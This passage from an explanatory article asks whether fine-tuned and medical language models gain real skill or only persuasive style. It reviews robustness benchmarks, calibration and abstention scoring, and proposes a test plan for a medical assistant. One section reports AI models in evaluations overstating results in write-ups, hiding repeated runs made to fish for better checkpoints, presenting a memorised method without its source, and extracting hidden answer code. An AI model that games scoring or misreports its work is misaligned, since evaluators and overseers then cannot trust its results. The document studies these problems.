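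- *HealthContradict* (2025) reports that a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than the original on medical exam questions, although the differences between models of this size were small.
- *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested critical reading of biomedical papers. Google's MedGemma did about as well as the general Gemma 3, and in several cases a general model beat its medical version.
- In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), the medical models BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM were worse than their general counterparts at judging how well papers report clinical trials. Most of the criteria required finding information in the paper, not medical knowledge.

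Not all of this evidence counts against instruction tuning. Most of the models in the 2024 comparison had been further pretrained on medical text, not instruction-tuned. The two exceptions suggest that training on questions and answers may even help. Ghosh and colleagues tested instruction tuning directly. In their medical test, a model lightly tuned on general examples beat one fully tuned on medical examples, but the result relied on GPT-4's ratings.

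Developers can help clinicians without a specialized medical model. AI Consult used an ordinary GPT-4o with a prompt that included Penda's own procedures and a summary of clinical guidelines. The clinics can therefore switch to a better general model when one becomes available, without repeating any training.

### Did instruction tuning cause the harm?

The harms in medicine and law show that people rely on plausible wrong answers, but not that instruction tuning produced those answers. Most of the chatbots had also gone through preference training or RL, either of which could have made their answers more convincing or more accurate. In the trials with planted errors, researchers wrote the mistakes into the advice, so the model's training can't have caused them. Invented citations may start in pretraining, because a model trained on many court opinions can continue a legal argument with text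 that looks like a citation.

People can also over-rely on advice that contains no fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category on a standard scale, and they believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

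| Experience of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was larger than in the trial with GPT-4o, even though this study involved no language model. The first ten correct suggestions had given the radiologists a reason to trust the system. According to the review, it is plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but the studies it found had not tested this directly. Sergeeva and colleagues' comparison of explanations with bare verdicts is relevant, but their participants were members of the public, and the explanations differed from the verdicts in content as well as style.

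Over-reliance on a competent model can also cause harm. Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks* reports on a study in which a language model did better than doctors at clinical reasoning. People may accept such a model's occasional errors because it is usually right, so over-reliance could occur even without superficial training.

To find out how much instruction tuning contributes, a study would have to vary the training and the style separately:

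1. Start with one base model and make several versions of it. One would get only a prompt, another SFT on expert answers that go beyond its knowledge, and another SFT on answers limited to what it knows. Further copies would then go through preference training or RL.
2. Measure how often each version is right on the same new questions.
3. Rewrite every answer in both a plain and an expert style, and have specialists confirm that the content is unchanged.
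4. Assign readers at random to a version and a style, with additional groups that see only the verdict or get no AI advice. Record which right and wrong answers they accept, and what they decide.

The results would separate a loss of accuracy from an increase in persuasiveness. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong and a the share of wrong answers that readers accept. The share of all answers that are accepted errors is e · a, and the change from version 0 to version 1 is

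`e1·a1 − e0·a0 = (e1 − e0)·a0 + e1·(a1 − a0)`

The first term is the part due to a change in accuracy, and the second is the part due to a change in how readily people accept wrong answers. Here are some invented results for 100 answers:

| Version | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a prompt | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| After SFT | 40 | 70% | 28 |
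| After SFT and RL | 24 | 75% | 18 |

In this example, SFT adds eight accepted errors without changing the model's accuracy, as expected if the training is superficial. If putting the SFT model's answers in the plain style brought the number of accepted errors back down to 20, style would explain the whole increase. The version with RL is the most convincing when it is wrong, but readers accept the fewest errors from it because it is wrong less often.

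## Tests that show whether the skill is there

A study like this must accurately measure how often each version is right, and an ordinary benchmark score may not do that. A model can gain marks by memorising the questions or picking up clues from the answer options. It can also gain them by learning the answer format, as Kung and Peng showed with their guessing baseline. More demanding tests change something that should make little difference to a model with the skill, then check whether the tested model's score falls. But each of these tests can also make a competent model look superficial.

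### Changing the surface of a problem

The simplest way to alter a problem is to change its details but not the method for solving it. The correct total in the bakery problem described earlier was $694. Replacing the 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen with 3 dozen bagels at $71 a dozen changes the total to $703. A model that can do the arithmetic should solve both versions about equally often, and one that still answers $694 has probably memorised the original. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, turns school mathematics problems into templates whose details can be changed in this way. A tester can also add an irrelevant detail, such as the year the bakery opened, to see whether the model uses it in the calculation.

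A lower score on the new versions suggests memorisation only if those versions are no harder than the originals. Changing 3 dozen to 17 dozen makes the multiplication harder, and a detail meant to be irrelevant may matter. Testers can check for this by giving the same versions to the base model or to people.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on seven versions of each medical exam question. One was the original. Each of the others moved the right option to last place, removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three wrong options, replaced the right option with "None of the provided options", or removed all the options. The table shows one leading model and three general models, each paired with its medical version.

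| | Average accuracy | Right on all seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% |
| Med42 8B (medical) | 58.0% | 12.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| MediPhi 3.8B (medical) | 54.9% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6% | 6.3% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 52.1% | 3.3% |

The second column looks alarming partly because a model has seven chances to fail each question. If GPT-5-mini's mistakes were independent, it would get all seven versions right only about 31% of the time (0.844 to the seventh power). It got all seven right 58% of the time, so its answers were much more consistent than its average accuracy alone would predict.

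Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training made models no more reliable. This is true of two pairs of medical and general models, but Med42 beat its general counterpart on both measures. MedGemma comes closest to the pattern superficial training would produce, because its average accuracy rose while the share of questions it answered correctly in every version fell by half.

They also hid the questions and showed three leading models only the answer options. The models still typically got 40% to 50% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) also reports that leading models often answer medical questions with images correctly after researchers remove the image. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for some exams, because a model that scores 50% may have learned little except which kinds of option tend to be right.

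### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question and confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them.

| | Original questions | Right option replaced |
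|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score about the same on each. In their view, a drop suggests that the model relies on familiar patterns. The two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which fits this explanation.

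But the new version is also harder, because a model must be confident that every remaining option is wrong before it chooses "None of the other answers", whereas in the original it only has to recognise the right option. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models pick whichever option seems least wrong. This is sensible in an exam that asks for the best available choice, and a model that knows a lot of medicine may still do it.

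People do worse on such questions too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "None of the above" was the right answer. A drop of about 20 points is within the range Bedi and colleagues found for models, so it doesn't distinguish a model that matches patterns from an ordinary student.

Replacing an option can also spoil a question. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about the name for an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure. The right answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. A researcher who replaces options automatically may therefore count sensible answers as mistakes. Bedi and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the 68 questions their clinician had confirmed.

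Tam and colleagues then tested whether training would close the gap. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on ordinary exam questions only, and other copies on a mix of ordinary questions and questions with "None of the above" as a right or wrong option.

| Accuracy | Ordinary questions only | SFT with "None of the above" | Preference training with "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
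| "None of the above" is right | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

Accuracy on standard questions barely changed after training, so the models had probably not learned many new facts. Most of the original gap must have come from the models choosing "None of the above" too rarely. But the trained models also did worse when that option was wrong, which suggests that they had partly learned to choose it more often. So a fair test needs some questions where "None of the above" is right and some where it is wrong.

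### Explaining a concept and then using it

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams for people depend on patterns like this. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions are enough to detect a misunderstanding. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the same exam without being able to use the concepts they explain. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

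"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether something was an example of it, produce its own example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

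The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also got about 27% of their judgements of examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a 55% failure rate because they doubled the error rate on this task, so that random guessing would have a failure rate of 100%.

The gap shows that a good definition is weak evidence of skill in a model. The comparison with people is less secure, because the study did not measure how often people who give a correct definition fail the same tasks. Many economics students, for example, can define a Nash equilibrium but cannot find one. Some answer labels also required judgement. For the psychological biases, experts classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

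A second, automated test had each model write new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade its own answers. Claude 3.5, for example, correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked the answer wrong. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and the paper again doubles this figure to 62%.

The tests can give very different impressions of the same model. When o3-mini produced examples of concepts and later judged them, it was almost perfectly consistent, with a doubled disagreement rate of 3%. On the test with related questions, its doubled rate was 66%. GPT-4o's doubled rates were 64% and 46%, respectively. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

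The same design could work in medicine. A tester could ask a model to explain why a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, then give it a patient's blood results and medication list and check whether it flags the drug. Giving doctors the same cases would provide the missing human comparison.

### Confidence and declining to answer

A model that knows less than its style suggests should also be overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting answers into groups with similar stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the accuracy of each group:

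`ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|`

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 with 60% confidence and gets 56 right, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12. Its confidence therefore differs from its accuracy by 12 percentage points on average.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This model gets 63% right overall, so if its stated confidence were always 63%, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help a reader decide which answers to trust. The original, overconfident version would help more. It would score about 0.58 on the AUC, the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, compared with 0.50 for constant confidence. ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers,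 and small groups can look badly calibrated by chance.

A model's confidence may also barely fall when its accuracy drops sharply. When Tam and colleagues replaced the correct options, the probability GPT-4o-mini gave the option it chose fell by only about three percentage points on average.

Testers can measure the same ability by letting a model decline to answer and penalizing wrong answers, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k / (1 + k).

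If a wrong dose does three times as much harm as a right one does good, k is 3 and the threshold is 75%. Answering gains an average of 0.2 points at 80% confidence and loses an average of 0.2 at 70%.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers all 200 questions and gets 140 right, while model B answers 120 and gets 108 right. Over all 200 questions, A's accuracy is 70% and B's is 54%. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, A scores 140 − 180 = −40 and B scores 108 − 36 = 72.

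The tester has to state the penalty in the prompt, because otherwise the model has no reason to decline. A model that declines every question also scores zero, which is higher than A's score even though the model is useless. The tester can check whether B declines the right questions by making it answer the ones it declined. If it gets 90% of those right, the same as for the questions it originally answered, it was declining at random.

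The wording of the option to decline makes a large difference. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, one based on difficult real cases from the journal JAMA. It replaced the right option with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose these options about 50%, 25% and 20% of the time. The other options were wrong in every version, so the model gave a wrong answer more often when the alternative was to admit doubt or ask for help.

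In another version, models could choose either "None of the above" or "I don't know". Across the three question sets, they chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases on average and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

These figures may overstate the problem. The JAMA questions ask what a doctor should do next, and the second-best step may still be reasonable. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how close the wrong options were to the right one. If clinicians had checked the altered questions, as they did in the MedQA study, they might have rejected many of them.

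Guo and colleagues also report that larger models have a greater "humility deficit", the gap between accuracy when the right option is present and the rate of declining when it is absent. A model can have a larger deficit and still be better at both. For example, a model with 80% accuracy that declines 50% of the time has a deficit of 30 points, compared with 20 points for a model with 40% accuracy that declines 20% of the time.

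### Measuring the result

Some tasks produce a result that testers can measure without relying on what the model writes about it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used such a task to test whether models can do original research. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. The models had no internet access. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen SDPO.

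On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. When Epoch compared methods after similar amounts of time and excluded inflated results, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. They described the new methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely mentioned the existing work they drew on. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above a typical one. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

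Like the answers of the 2023 imitation models, the write-ups have the form of expert work without the result. But this resemblance is not evidence that SFT caused the problem. Owen and Bye think the models were probably exploiting the scoring, a habit more often associated with RL. The test is also demanding, since SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human researchers with the same budget would also have found nothing as good. It covers only one task, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to research ability.

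A measured result can also be misleading. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, which it had probably memorised from its training data, without mentioning the source. Someone who looked only at the score could have thought the model had invented the method. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the final measurement depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

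A test's set-up can also hide a skill that the model has. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after a change in how the test software handled the model's earlier work. The official software had deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions as well. A tester who saw only the first score could have put it down to a lack of ability, when it was partly due to these deletions.

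Much professional work has no automatic check, so testers need people to grade it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they use for people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) describes a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results show that current models can do a good part of such work but still fall short of the standard, which is easy to miss when the output looks professional.

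### A test plan for a medical assistant

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a base model on doctors' answers and wants to know whether it has learned any medicine. The following plan combines the tests above.

1. Write about 300 four-choice questions that the model can't have seen, and make three altered versions of each. One changes irrelevant details, such as the patient's job. Another changes a decisive detail, such as kidney function, so that a different option becomes right. The third replaces the right option with "none of the other answers". Have doctors check every version, and keep 200 questions that are clear in all of them. Add some questions where "none of the other answers" is wrong, to catch a model that always picks it.
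2. Give the base model and the assistant the same prompt, with worked examples that show the answer format, and accept a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. Random guessing would get about 50 of the 200 right. Also run both models with the questions hidden, to see how much the options give away.
3. Repeat the original questions, this time allowing "I don't know" and announcing a three-point penalty for wrong answers.
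4. After each answer to an original question, reply that it is incorrect. In a separate run, only ask the model to review its answer, the neutral control that Aneesh and colleagues used in chemistry.
5. Ask the questions without options. Have an editor rewrite all the answers in one plain style without changing their content, and have doctors who don't know the source grade them as right or wrong. Ask other raters to compare the assistant's answers with the base model's, first as written and then in the plain style.

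The table shows invented results for the base model and two possible assistants. Counts are out of 200.

| | Base model | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on original questions | 116 | 120 | 152 |
| Right with irrelevant details changed | 114 | 115 | 149 |
| Right with a decisive detail changed | 98 | 95 | 137 |
| Right with the right option replaced | 80 | 76 | 118 |
| Right with the question hidden | 64 | 66 | 68 |
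| Points with a penalty for wrong answers | −22 | −112 | 80 |
| Right answers abandoned when told "incorrect" | 22% | 30% | 15% |
| Right answers abandoned after neutral review | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Free-text answers that doctors graded right | 92 | 90 | 134 |
| Raters preferred it to the base model, as written | – | 74% | 78% |
| Raters preferred it to the base model, plain style | – | 51% | 69% |

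Assistant A has style without competence. Raters strongly prefer its answers as written, but the preference disappears when all the answers are rewritten in the same style, and doctors find no more correct answers than before tuning. Rewriting the answers tests the effect of style directly, while a style-controlled leaderboard can only estimate it from votes. The penalty also shows that A is overconfident. The base model declined 70 questions, while A declined only four and got 77 of the rest wrong.

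Assistant B has learned some medicine. It does better on every version of the questions, and raters still prefer it in the plain style. Their preference shrinks from 78% to 69%, though, so some of its appeal comes from style.

The drop after replacing the right option is not useful by itself, because all three models lose between 34 and 44 right answers. The developer should compare the assistant's drop with the base model's:

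`extra drop = (original − altered)_assistant − (original − altered)_base`

For A, this is (120 − 76) − (116 − 80) = 8 questions, and for B it is −2. A's extra drop could easily be chance. The pushback results are also secondary, since a model can have the skill to answer correctly and still change its answer when a user objects.

Other patterns of results would suggest other problems. If an assistant got 152 original questions right but only 115 after irrelevant details changed, it would probably have memorised the questions or close variants. If it beat the base model only when the prompt had no worked examples, it would have learned mainly the answer format. If it did badly only on questions with a replaced option, it might have the medical knowledge but too rarely reject every choice.

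A test of 200 questions can detect a gain as large as B's, but it can't prove that A learned nothing. Suppose that on 40 of the original questions, either A or the base model is right and the other is wrong. The 95% margin of error on A's lead is then about 12 questions, so its lead of four is compatible with anything from a loss of eight questions to a gain of 16 (eight percentage points). With 2,000 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the margin would shrink from about six percentage points to two.
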